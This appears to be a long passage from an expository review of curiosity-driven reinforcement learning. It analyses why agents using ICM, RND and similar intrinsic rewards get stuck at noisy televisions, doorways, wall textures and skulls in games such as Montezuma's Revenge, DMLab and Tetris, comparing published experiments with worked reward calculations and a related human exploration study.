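To see how large the effect could be, suppose an agent at the frontier can attempt a jump. If it succeeds, it reaches a room that gives a reward of 2 per step from then on, which is worth 200 at a discount factor of 0.99. If it fails, the game restarts. When returns stop at death, the jump is worth attempting only if the risk of death is below 50 percent. When returns continue through the reset, a failed jump is still worth 43, and the acceptable risk rises to about 64 percent. At a discount factor of 0.999, the limit is still 50 percent if returns stop at death, but it rises to about 92 percent if they continue, because 100 steps of dull scenery matter little to an agent that looks 1,000 steps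 ahead.

Non-episodic agents should therefore die more often in dangerous places and find more rooms. The experiment confirmed that they find more rooms, but Burda and colleagues didn't report how often either kind of agent died, so caution is a plausible but unmeasured reason for the difference. The evidence on discounting is mixed. In the experiment without a score, agents with a discount factor of 0.999 found more rooms than agents with 0.99, but Burda and colleagues later describe that difference as not significant. When they added the score, raising the discount factor for intrinsic rewards to 0.999 made performance worse.

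Adding the score also narrowed the gap between episodic and non-episodic curiosity. The non-episodic agents still found more rooms, but the average scores were similar. Burda and colleagues think the score preserved useful behavior that an agent would otherwise have dropped once it became boring.

### When dying is itself surprising

The boredom explanation concerns what follows a death, but the death itself can be one of the more surprising moments in a game. When Mario dies, the screen goes black and then the level reappears. Both changes are far larger than those in an ordinary step.

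The RND paper plots the intrinsic reward during one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The torch produced the largest spike. Of the smaller spikes that Burda and colleagues labelled, four coincide with lost lives and eight with narrow escapes from an enemy. They describe the smaller spikes as responses to fairly rare events that the agent had already met several times. Although the agent had died many times, the intrinsic reward for dying had not yet disappeared.

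A single burst of reward is usually too small to make dying worthwhile. In the worked example, it would have to exceed 57, which is what the agent earns in 57 steps at the frontier. But the threshold falls as the frontier gives less reward. If the frontier gives only 0.2 per step, the agent loses about 6 by dying, so a burst of 7 would make death worthwhile. A curious agent should therefore be most likely to seek death when it has run out of other things to discover, at least until its model has learned to predict deaths too.

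The intrinsic reward for a familiar scene can also rise again after falling. Hwang and colleagues studied RND agents in the game Jamesbond, where the player moves in one direction and can't turn back. They recorded an episode and calculated the intrinsic reward at the moments just before the agent died, using RND networks from three stages of training. The reward at every one of these moments fell between 20 million and 60 million frames, as it should, but had risen again by 100 million. The researchers suspect that the agent was by then spending more time in a later part of the game, set in the ocean with different enemies, and that the predictor network had forgotten the earlier scenes.

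The network also forgot the opening of the game, which undermines the assumption that the opening stays boring. Every episode of Jamesbond starts with the same image, yet the intrinsic reward for that image kept rising during training. To find out why, Hwang and colleagues trained RND on a grid of 100 squares that an agent crossed at random. When every episode lasted 200 steps, the reward for the starting square fell. When each episode was 10 steps longer than the one before, the reward rose, because the network trained for longer on other squares between visits to the start.

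An agent that gets better at surviving has longer episodes, which may make the opening interesting again and weaken the agent's reason to survive. In the table, raising the reward of the opening from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces what the agent loses by dying from 57 to 32. The Jamesbond agents also received the game score, so their play doesn't show what curiosity alone would do, but the forgetting happens in the network that computes the intrinsic reward. Hwang and colleagues found Breakout less vulnerable to this forgetting because the same bricks keep coming back.

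Tetris is the clearest case of curious agents failing to stay alive. Berseth and colleagues trained agents with ICM or RND alone on a small version of the game, with a 4-by-10 board and three-square pieces. Over six runs, the agents played worse as training went on. They kept making new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and the stack reached the top. After each game over, the run continued with an empty board, so the agents did not lose their future rewards by dying.

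The formula for the loss from dying suggests why they had so little to lose. At most 13 pieces fit on that board if no rows are cleared, so an agent that dies can soon get back to a crowded, unfamiliar board. If each piece counts as a step, dying loses the agent 11 out of 100 in the worked example, compared with 57 when the way back takes 100 steps. Skilled play also adds little novelty. Berseth and colleagues estimated how varied the states were under different policies, and in Tetris RND scored 18.6 against 17.1 for random play, a difference within the margin of error. In the Atari game Gravitar, RND scored 198.6 against 167.8.

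Berseth and colleagues call environments like Tetris unstable because new situations arise whatever the agent does. Their curious agents took more and more damage from fireballs in Doom. When controlling a simulated two-legged robot on a cliff edge or a pedestal, the curious agents jumped off, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls". But in another experiment, a humanoid trained on prediction error alone learned to stay upright.

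## A maze with a television the agent can control

The noisy-television problem is the risk that a curious agent will find a source of randomness and keep going back to it. Schmidhuber described an early version in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), where an agent sits in front of a screen of white noise that it can neither predict nor learn from. He compared it with an agent that always stays in the dark and can predict everything it sees, and argued that a reward for curiosity should favor neither.

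### Ten channels chosen at random

Suppose a television has ten channels, and each press of a button switches to one of them at random. Once the forward model has learned the true probability pᵢ of each channel i, the average reward for a press is the entropy of the outcome:

average r = Σ pᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

If the ten channels are equally likely, the agent earns −ln 0.1, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms), for every press. It earns −ln 1, which is zero, for a step along a corridor that its model has learned perfectly. Burda and colleagues conclude that an agent with a perfect model will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

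The squared-error reward has the same problem. Suppose the features are ten numbers, with a 1 for the channel on the screen and a 0 for the others. The guess with the smallest average error is 0.1 for every channel. Whichever channel appears, the error is 0.9² for that channel plus 0.1² for each of the other nine, or 0.9 in total. Predicting a single channel with certainty would give an average error of 1.8. The best guess is an average that never appears on the screen, so its error never goes away. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, write that this leaves the agent "forever curious about the stochastic behavior".

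Surprisal and squared error can still rank televisions differently. If the ten channels show almost identical shades of grey, a press still gives 2.3 nats of surprisal, but the squared error is close to zero because the features barely change. Burda and colleagues explained the problem in terms of entropy but trained their agents on squared error, so the agents should have preferred random events that change the features a lot.

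Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta measured the leftover reward using images of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by another zero, and a one by a random digit from two to nine. Even after training had converged, the prediction-error reward was higher after a one than after a zero. Each trial lasted a single step and had no goal, so the experiment shows how randomness affects the reward but not how an agent would respond.

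The agent also loses a constant reward when it leaves the television. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that presses the button at every step has a return of 230 nats. If it walks 20 familiar steps to an unexplored room and 20 steps back, it loses 76 nats of that return. The surprise in the room is discounted because it comes 20 steps later, so it would have to be about 93 nats to make up for the loss. A single view that the model had given a probability of 1 percent provides only 4.6 nats. An unseen room may well provide more than 93 nats at first, because the model predicts so many of its details badly. But that surprise shrinks with every visit, while the reward for changing channels stays the same.

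### Why the remote control matters

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one the agent turns on by pressing a button. ICM's inverse-dynamics features are meant to filter out the first kind, since static that changes by itself doesn't help the network predict the agent's action.

In their 2017 paper, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the agent's view with white noise to test whether it would drown out useful prediction errors. The agents were also rewarded for reaching a goal about 270 steps away. Those using ICM still achieved a perfect score, while those whose curiosity was based on raw pixels did much worse than they had without the noise. The noise covered the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so no place was noisier than another, and the experiment couldn't test whether an agent would stay beside a source of noise.

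The filter fails when the agent has a remote control. If the picture on the television changes from a cat to a mountain, the agent must have pressed the button, so the picture now helps the network predict the action. The network computes the features of each observation separately, so it can detect the change only if the cat and the mountain have different features. Training therefore puts information about the pictures into the features. The forward model then has to predict which picture comes next, which is impossible.

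*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites the 2018 maze experiment by Burda and colleagues to demonstrate this weakness. That experiment gave the agent a remote control, but didn't include a comparison with a television the agent couldn't control. For agents with random features, control shouldn't matter much, because a frozen random network can't filter out static.

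### The maze experiment

Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms in Unity, a game engine. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. When the researchers added a curiosity reward, with either inverse-dynamics or random features, the agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

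The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. With both kinds of features, the television "drastically slows down learning", but with enough training the agents "do sometimes converge" to reaching the goal consistently. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that an agent "sometimes gets trapped", and compared the agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Agents in other experiments have found similar distractions on their own.

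The published curves show how much task reward the agents earned, not how long they spent at the television. The evidence that they watched it is a video. Attraction to the random channels would explain the slower learning, but the television could also have slowed it in two other ways. The extra action doesn't move the agent, so an agent choosing actions at random covers less ground. The agent also has to learn that the pictures are unrelated to where the goal is. A useful comparison would have been a television that showed its channels in a fixed order, which would have had both effects without the randomness.

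An experiment in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) helps separate these effects because it included agents with no curiosity reward. A television appeared in the lower right quarter of the agent's view, in randomly generated mazes where every visit to a goal earned 10 points. In the harder version, the agent never started in the same room as the goal. The table gives average scores over 30 runs.

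| Maze and agent | No television | Ten pictures, changed by an action | Static that changes by itself | Static changed by an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, task reward only | 27.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Easier maze, task reward and ICM | 23.8 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Harder maze, task reward only | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Harder maze, task reward and ICM | 11.2 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

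In the easier maze, the television cut the score of agents without curiosity by more than half, so a distracting screen can slow learning even when the agent gets no reward for watching it. The harder maze gives better evidence against curiosity, because the ten pictures cut the ICM agents' score by more than half but barely affected the agents without curiosity.

Two results don't fit the theory well. Static that changed by itself hurt the ICM agents about as much as static they controlled, although inverse-dynamics features should filter out the uncontrolled static. The number of pictures also made little difference. Going from 3 pictures to 30 raises the entropy of a press from 1.1 to 3.4 nats, but in the harder maze the ICM agents scored 3.8 with 3 pictures and 4.9 with 30. Scores only indirectly measure how much an agent watches. This television was also always in view, so the agent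 never had to choose between watching and walking.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta later reused the Unity maze, again with a reward for reaching the goal. With the television present, agents rewarded for prediction error did worse than agents whose reward for noise was designed to fade over time. The two kinds of agent did about equally well when there was no television.

### Did the agents watch forever?

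Later accounts often describe the result as more extreme than it was. Savinov and colleagues write that "the agent learns to switch channels forever" instead of moving. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) write in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, that such an agent "would eventually stay in front of the TV forever". Quartz used the same claim as a headline, *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, but Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, says in the article that the agent sometimes left the television when its surroundings seemed more interesting. Quartz also reports that agents sometimes died on purpose to see the Game Over screen, but Burda and colleagues wrote that their agents avoided dying.

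The agents in the maze experiments were rewarded for reaching a goal as well as for curiosity. The goal reward stayed the same however familiar the maze became, so they had a lasting reason to leave the television. An agent driven only by curiosity would have no such reason, so the experiments may understate how long it would stay. Once it had found the television and learned the rest of the maze, it could reasonably be expected to stay forever.

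The goal may also have discouraged the agents from leaving the television. When Burda and colleagues combined curiosity with Atari scores, they kept the end-of-episode signal. If they did the same in the maze and an episode ended at the goal, an agent that reached it would have given up all further reward from the television for a single reward of 1.

### People who kept exploring at random

People can also spend a long time in random surroundings. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, analysed the choices of 57 people who moved between images by clicking one of three disks. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that led back to the start. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a randomly chosen image from a set of 50. From there, two disks led to other random images in the set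 and the third led back to the path.

The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had designed the task so that each person would almost certainly reach the same goal every time. People who kept finding the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, and they searched for just as long in the later rounds as in the earlier ones. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random images, although they couldn't earn more money by doing so. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole path from memory, so poor learning doesn't easily explain the wandering.

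Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared models of what the participants were seeking. A model in which people seek novelty, meaning images they have seldom seen, fitted the choices better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain. It predicted more than 60 percent of choices in the last round, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The researchers caution that the model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, is better seen as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think.

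The human finding therefore differs from the Unity maze finding, where the curiosity reward was for prediction error. Suppose a person spends half the time among the 50 random images and half on the six path images. Each random image then takes up about 1 percent of the steps and has a novelty of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, while each path image takes up about 8 percent and has a novelty of 2.5. The random part stays attractive because it contains so many images. If it had only two, a novelty-seeker would soon get used to both, but a surprise-seeker would keep earning 0.69 nats per click.

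Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the task to switching channels or scrolling through social media, where each action brings up something different, rather than to staring at static. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same group, also found that novelty drove people's exploration before they first reached a reward, while surprise made them learn faster.

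Other experiments suggest that people can avoid what they cannot learn. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let people choose among learning activities and found evidence that they track their own progress, which helps them avoid wasting effort on unlearnable activities. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* reports that people given no external reward tended to stay in an environment while their predictions were improving and to leave as the improvement slowed. Someone who behaved this way would soon turn off a noisy television. The hope of a bigger prize may explain why many of Modirshanechi's participants kept exploring, but it can't explain why those who had already found the 4-franc goal did.

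## An agent that shoots at walls instead of exploring

Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze because they expected it to distract a curious agent. Savinov and colleagues did not deliberately add a distraction to their mazes, which came from DeepMind Lab (DMLab), a first-person 3D simulator. DMLab equips every agent with a gadget that fires something like a laser beam. Firing it was optional and did not help the agents find the goal, but the agents with an ICM reward fired it persistently.

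The agents saw a small color image and had nine actions: moving forward or backward, stepping left or right, turning left or right, turning either way while moving forward, and firing. Each episode took place in a maze with a new layout and new wall textures, and lasted two minutes, or 1,800 steps. Each method trained for 20 million steps, with 30 random seeds. Savinov and colleagues write that they did not look for a set of actions that would make ICM fail, and that earlier work on DMLab had used the same set.

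The firing first appeared in mazes where agents seldom found the goal. These were the harder mazes from the television experiment, without the television, and a version with doors that made the routes longer. Videos show the ICM agent firing until it ran out of ammunition. It still scored 2.7 points per episode in the mazes with doors, against 1.5 for an agent without curiosity. At 10 points per goal, that is about one goal every four episodes instead of every seven. Curiosity still helped a little, as long as the agent also had a goal reward to learn from.

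### Coverage without a goal reward

Savinov and colleagues then removed the goal reward from the easier mazes. To measure exploration, they divided the floor into a grid and counted how many different squares an agent entered in each episode. They compared ICM, the same learning algorithm without curiosity, and their own method, which rewards an agent for reaching scenes far from those in its memory. They also trained a reference agent whose reward was the square count itself.

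| Agent | All nine actions | Firing removed |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| No curiosity | 191 | 217 |
| Memory-based reward | 475 | 492 |
| Rewarded for new squares | 796 | 795 |

With all nine actions, the ICM agent entered a new square about once every 25 steps, compared with once every 9 for the agent without curiosity and once every 4 for the agent with the memory-based reward. The gap between the first two isn't due to chance, because their scores varied little from run to run, with standard deviations of 2 and 12.

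The agent without curiosity had no reward in this test. Its learning algorithm had only a small built-in bonus for varied actions to optimize, so the agent in effect pressed buttons at random. Savinov and colleagues make this point about a simulated ant they trained without a reward, and it applies equally to the maze. The ICM agent therefore covered less than half as much ground as random button presses would have. On Atari, by contrast, the curiosity-only agents beat random play in most games.

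Trying to survive can't explain the result. The episodes had a fixed length, so the agent could not die or end a run early.

The ICM agent's coverage had risen to a sharp peak earlier in training and then fallen. Savinov and colleagues conclude that ICM "will exhaust its curiosity very quickly" in a world without rewards. They worry that in a real task an agent might pass its peak before it finds the first task reward, so researchers would have to tune the method for each game.

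"Exhaust" may be the wrong word for what happened. If the intrinsic reward had run out everywhere, the bonus for varied actions should have pushed the agent back towards random behavior, and its coverage towards 191. Its coverage fell far below that, and the videos show it firing even more than it did in the mazes with a goal. It looks more like the agent stopped moving around because it still had a source of reward. Early in training, the forward model predicts everything badly, so the agent gets a large reward for walking into a new corridor. Once the model has learned how corridors generally look, walking yields less reward, while a shot may yield almost as much as before.

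### The same agent without a gun

To test whether the firing action alone caused the poor exploration, Savinov and colleagues removed it and trained the agents again. The ICM agent's coverage rose from 72 to 87, but the agent without curiosity also improved, from 191 to 217. An agent that picks among nine actions at random fires on about one step in nine, so without that action it should make about nine-eighths as many moves. If coverage grew in proportion, it would rise from 191 to 215, close to the measured 217.

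Removing the gun barely improved the ICM agent's exploration relative to the agent without curiosity. With the gun, the ICM agent covered 38 percent as many squares as the other agent, and without it, 40 percent. Firing may still have hurt exploration in the first experiment, because the agent in the second one had learned a different habit. In the videos, it tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures.

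Savinov and colleagues suggest that an agent can change its view most when it stands next to a wall, which makes the next image harder to predict. Geometry supports this, at least for sideways steps. A step of 10 centimeters shifts a point on a wall 20 centimeters away by about 27 degrees across the field of view, but a point five meters away by only about 1 degree. Close to a wall, each step can therefore replace much of the image with a pattern that was out of view.

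The forward model also can't remember that pattern, because it can't use what the agent saw two seconds earlier. An agent that moves back and forth along a brightly patterned wall may keep earning reward from the same few meters. The random textures make this worse, because a model can't memorize the walls of one maze and use them in the next.

Savinov and colleagues present the wall explanation as a hypothesis based on watching videos. They measured coverage but didn't report how many shots the agents fired, how long they stood near walls, or how large the prediction error was for each action. They could have tested the hypothesis by giving every wall the same plain texture. If the textures were keeping the agent in place, this change should have raised its coverage towards that of the agent without curiosity.

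### Predictable, but not for this agent

An agent can't predict a random television channel, but Savinov and Lillicrap write that it should in theory be able to predict what a shot will look like. They say this is too hard in practice because it "apparently requires a deeper knowledge of physics" than a standard agent has.

For the agent's reward, the difference disappears. Suppose a shot can produce ten different images, depending on the distance, angle and texture of the wall, and the forward model can't work out which one will follow. The best it can do is to give each image a probability of 10 percent. Each shot then earns the agent 2.3 nats, exactly as much as a press of the button on a television with ten random channels. The average reward is the sum of the outcome's own randomness, H, and the model's distance from the truth, D:

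| Source of surprise | H | D | Reward per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random channels, perfect model | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Ten possible shot images, model cannot tell which | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten possible shot images, model narrows them to two | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ten possible shot images, model can tell which | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent receives only the sum, so it has the same incentive to shoot as it would to change channels. Burda and colleagues allowed for this in their large-scale study, writing that prediction error will be higher in places the agent has seldom visited "or in areas with complex dynamics". D may stay high for a shot because the model is too simple, was trained badly or lacks information. For instance, Savinov and colleagues removed the on-screen display, so the agent may have been unable to see that its ammunition was about to run out.

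ICM's features don't filter out the flash on the wall because it reveals which action the agent took. They don't filter out a television with a remote control for the same reason. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robotics paper, describes ICM as rewarding outcomes that are difficult but possible to predict, and the result of a shot at a wall fits that description.

No model can predict a random channel, but a larger forward model might learn to predict shots, and the agent would then stop seeking them out. Savinov and colleagues didn't try this, though it would have directly tested Savinov and Lillicrap's explanation. But a better model might not have made the agent explore. When the researchers took the gun away, the agent moved on to the walls, and it might have done the same once it had learned to predict its shots.

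ICM doesn't reduce coverage everywhere. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested it in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where agents move between tiles, pick up keys and open doors. The ICM agents covered more of the map than agents without curiosity in two of the five worlds, for at least part of training, and about the same in two others. In the fifth, the larger of two worlds with a locked door, their coverage was similar or worse. These agents also had a task reward, which limits the comparison with the DMLab result. But we would expect these results if actions with complicated visual effects cause the problem, since opening a door in MiniGrid changes little more than one tile.

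Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also point out that most experiments on intrinsic rewards report only how much task reward the agents collect. They know of only a handful of papers that look at how the agents behave. In the DMLab mazes with doors, an experimenter who looked only at the scores would have concluded that curiosity helped.

### Why a shot earns nothing from memory

The memory-based reward doesn't depend on predicting the next image. At the start of each episode the agent's memory is empty. At every step, a network compares the current view with the views in memory and estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within a few steps, five in the main experiments. The reward is

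b = α × (β − C)

where C is close to 1 if the current view is within easy reach of the remembered ones and close to 0 if it is far from them, α sets the size of the reward, and β was 0.5 in the mazes. A view far from everything in memory earns about +0.5α, and the program adds it to the memory. After a shot, the agent is one step away from where it was before, however strange the flash looks. C stays close to 1, and the shot earns about −0.5α. Walking in circles is unprofitable for the same reason.

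Savinov and colleagues were comparing ICM with a method they had invented, but they took some care to be fair. In a fixed maze from the game engine VizDoom, their version of ICM matched the published results and learned to reach the goal every time. They tuned the settings of all the methods on the same DMLab task, the easier mazes with a goal reward, where every method worked reasonably well. They also counted the steps used to train the comparison network towards their own method's budget of 20 million steps.

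The coverage test still favored their method in two ways. Its comparison network had 13 million adjustable parameters, whereas ICM, whose model was supposedly too weak, added only about 0.3 million to the basic agent. The test also measured something close to what their method rewards, since both count what is new within the current episode and start again in the next. ICM's forward model carries what it has learned from one episode to the next, so the agent gets little reward for entering a familiar kind of corridor, even if it hasn't been there in the current episode. These advantages make the gap between 475 and 72 hard to interpret, but they don't affect the gap between 72 and 191, because the agent without curiosity had no extra network and no reward for coverage.

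The memory-based method also failed when its network was poor. When Savinov and colleagues used a simple formula in place of the part that compares two views, coverage dropped from 475 to 48. When they trained the network in a single-room DMLab level and then used it in the mazes, coverage was 43. Both are lower than ICM's 72. A shot earns nothing under this reward only if the network has learned that the views before and after it are one step apart.

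## Crossing rooms and jumping over skulls in Montezuma's Revenge

Two kinds of curious agent fell into repetitive habits in Montezuma's Revenge. One went back and forth between two rooms, and the other jumped over a skull again and again. Both received the game score as well as a curiosity reward, so their habits show how curiosity guides an agent once the score no longer does.

The player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, one screen-sized room at a time, past skulls, laser gates and disappearing floors. The first level has 24 rooms, four keys and six locked doors. Long stretches of play earn no points. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions. Burda and colleagues, who ran the experiments with both kinds of curious agent for their RND paper, report that an agent pressing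 buttons at random picks up that key once every few hundred thousand steps.

They clipped the score rewards to between −1 and 1 and gave them twice the weight of the curiosity reward. They also divided the curiosity reward by a running estimate of how much the curiosity returns varied. As a game becomes familiar and the curiosity reward shrinks, this division can enlarge what is left of it.

### Why a doorway stays surprising

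The agent that went back and forth between rooms got its curiosity reward from a forward model's prediction errors. OpenAI had expected curiosity to drive such an agent to discover rooms and interact with objects, because the game is largely deterministic. But the agents played with sticky actions, which made the results of their moves partly random.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced sticky actions to stop agents from succeeding by memorizing a sequence of button presses. On every frame, the game has a fixed chance, 25 percent in these experiments, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. One program tested in the paper replays the best sequence it has found. In Space Invaders, sticky actions cut its average score from 1,432 to 148, while a standard learning agent scored 673 without them and 687 with them. Sticky actions therefore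 do little harm to an agent that reacts to the screen, but they give an agent rewarded for prediction error a new source of reward.

Suppose the explorer is standing still near the right edge of a room, and the agent chooses to move right. The program holds each choice for four frames, and the explorer needs all four to reach the next room.

1. With a probability of 75 percent, the game obeys on the first frame. The explorer then moves for all four frames and crosses.
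2. Otherwise the game repeats "stand still" for at least one frame, and the explorer stops just short of the edge.
3. The forward model receives the current screen and the chosen action, but neither shows which of the two will happen. More training can't help.
4. The two outcomes look completely different, because crossing replaces the whole screen with a picture of another room.
5. As with the random television channels, the model's best guess is a blend of the outcomes, so it is always wrong.

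If q is the probability of crossing and d is the distance between the features of the two outcomes, the average reward for a perfectly trained model is

average r = q × (1 − q) × d²

With q at 0.75, this is about 0.19 × d². The agent can then earn a similar reward on the way back.

Sticky actions make moves uncertain everywhere, but d is large only at the edge of a room. In the middle of a room, a delayed step leaves the explorer slightly behind his predicted position, and the rest of the screen stays the same. If crossing changes the features ten times as much as a delayed step does, the reward at the edge is about a hundred times as large. Surprisal wouldn't increase at the edge in this way, because if every frame of delay shows on the screen, a change of action has an entropy of about 0.75 nats wherever the explorer stands.

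The agent also has to keep changing its action for sticky actions to make the outcome unpredictable. If it holds "right" all the way across a room, a repeated action is the same as the new one. Going back and forth provides the needed changes of direction.

Burda and colleagues noticed the oscillation when they analyzed the agent's behavior at the end of training, and they saw similar behavior in the Atari games Pitfall! and Private Eye. They don't report how often the agents crossed between rooms.

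### RND against forward-model error

Burda and colleagues compared the forward-model agent with an RND agent. Both predicted random features of the next observation, but the forward model predicted them from the current observation and the action, whereas RND's predictor received the next observation itself as input. The agents were otherwise the same, including their learning algorithm, treatment of resets and weighting of the score. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

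| Game | Score only | Score and forward-model error | Score and RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Later work has surpassed these scores. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) trained policies on the results of a search, and those policies average 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions. Their search used RND error to choose among equally high-scoring states, but they did not train an agent to maximize that error.

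In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model bonus was worse than no bonus at all. The oscillation can explain this, since an agent that earns a steady reward at a doorway has less reason to look for distant points. RND removes that reward because once its predictor has seen both rooms many times, neither is surprising, whichever one the agent ends up in. In Venture, the forward-model agent did almost as well as RND, and the agent without a bonus scored nothing, so forward-model error can still help an agent explore. In Pitfall!, no agent found positive rewards, so we can't tell from the scores whether the oscillation did any harm.

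The comparison varies only the prediction problem, but this changes two things at once. Sticky actions make the next screen partly impossible to predict, and predicting it is also harder than recognizing a screen the predictor can already see. An agent can be drawn to things that are merely too difficult for its model, as the shots at walls in DMLab suggest. To separate the effect of randomness from that of difficulty, researchers would have to turn off sticky actions and change nothing else.

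Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, did this with BYOL-Explore, a later method that also rewards errors in predicting future observations. Without sticky actions, their curiosity-only agents explored Montezuma's Revenge well. With sticky actions, the number of rooms found "instantly flatlines", and adding the game score helped only slightly. Another agent, whose reward was designed to leave out unpredictable events, found most of the rooms even with sticky actions on, so the randomness must have hurt exploration mainly through the reward, not by making the game too hard to play. Each result comes from three training runs, but together they are better evidence for the doorway explanation than the 2018 scores.

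Some games contain such traps even without sticky actions. In Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes, robbing banks and dropping dynamite on police cars. New banks appear in random places, and the dynamite explodes unpredictably. Jarrett and colleagues reasoned that an agent rewarded for prediction error would endlessly enter and leave mazes while dropping dynamite. Their BYOL-Explore agents made little progress in the game, with or without the score as a reward. But the researchers measured only scores, so they did not confirm that the agents behaved this way.

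### Dancing with skulls

RND agents avoided the doorway trap, but Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into a pattern of "interacting with potentially dangerous objects". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in Pitfall!

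The researchers could tell roughly when an agent had run out of points to earn because it kept separate estimates of its future score and its future curiosity reward. The level's layout makes this likely early in an episode. The final room is behind two locked doors, and each key opens only one door, so the agent has to save two keys for the end, although it would earn points immediately by using them on doors that are easier to find. The RND agents rarely saved both keys. An episode could last 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, so an agent that had used up its keys might have minutes left with no points within reach.

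Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent's habit of jumping over skulls "might be related" to how hard dangerous states are to reach. An agent constantly passes through empty corridors but is rarely in midair above a skull. RND's predictor therefore trains on fewer views of these jumps and makes larger errors on them.

Suppose the reward for a view falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen it. Earlier researchers used this rule for agents that count their visits, and RND's error follows it only roughly. Under this rule, a corridor seen a million times gives a reward of 0.001, while a jump seen 10,000 times gives 0.01, which is ten times as much.

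Rarity alone would not keep the agent at the skull for long, because the jump becomes less rare each time the agent makes it. A typical training run had almost 500 million steps, so an agent that spent just 1 percent of them on a single view would see it nearly 5 million times, and the jump would become less novel than the corridor.

The habit could last longer if jumping over a skull keeps producing new views. If the skull can be in 40 positions along its path, and the explorer can be in 40 positions and at 10 heights, there are 16,000 combinations, whereas an agent standing still in an empty room sees one picture. The real difference is smaller because a network generalizes between similar pictures. But this kind of variety also kept people clicking through 50 random images in the experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues.

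The plot of curiosity rewards in a single episode, described earlier, fits this explanation because the rewards spike at three difficult obstacles and at narrow escapes from enemies. The agent could therefore earn extra reward near danger, but one episode can't show that this reward caused the habit.

### Staying alive and staying near danger

The curiosity-only agents in the large-scale study avoided dying, while the RND agents stayed close to things that could kill them. The same kind of reward can produce both behaviors, because an agent may see unfamiliar views near a skull but sees familiar scenes after it dies.

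To compare the two effects, suppose the agent can stay in a safe spot that gives a reward of c per step, or beside a skull where it earns f per step and dies with probability p. Staying near the skull pays if

f − c > γ × p × (cost of a death)

The loss from a death here is the reward the agent would give up by returning from the safe spot to the opening. The opening and the discount factor γ are the same as in the earlier example. The curiosity return includes rewards after the reset, and the skull gives a reward of 1 per step.

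| Reward per step in the safe spot | Extra reward beside the skull | Cost of a death | Highest acceptable chance of dying per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | any |

An agent that has learned to jump reliably earns the most reward by surviving beside the skull, since death would interrupt the jumping. Staying near the skull conflicts with staying alive when the agent jumps poorly or the skull is hard to avoid. For example, if the safe spot gives a reward of 0.5 and each step beside the skull carries a 5 percent risk of death, the agent earns more by keeping away.

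Boredom makes the agent more willing to take risks, because the skull's advantage grows and the agent loses less by dying. The example exaggerates that loss by assuming that every death restarts the game. Montezuma's Revenge gives the player several lives, and the RND runs ended only when all of them were lost.

The score gives the agent little reason to avoid dying at this stage. The score return stopped at game over, so dying normally means losing future points, but an agent that expects no more points does not face that loss.

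In some games, dying is a useful way to get around. *TopoExplore* (2026), which describes a method for exploring such games, treats death in Pitfall! as "a usable left-edge teleport" and lets a run continue after a lost life. An agent could therefore seek death to reach another location, even if nothing in its training rewards danger itself.

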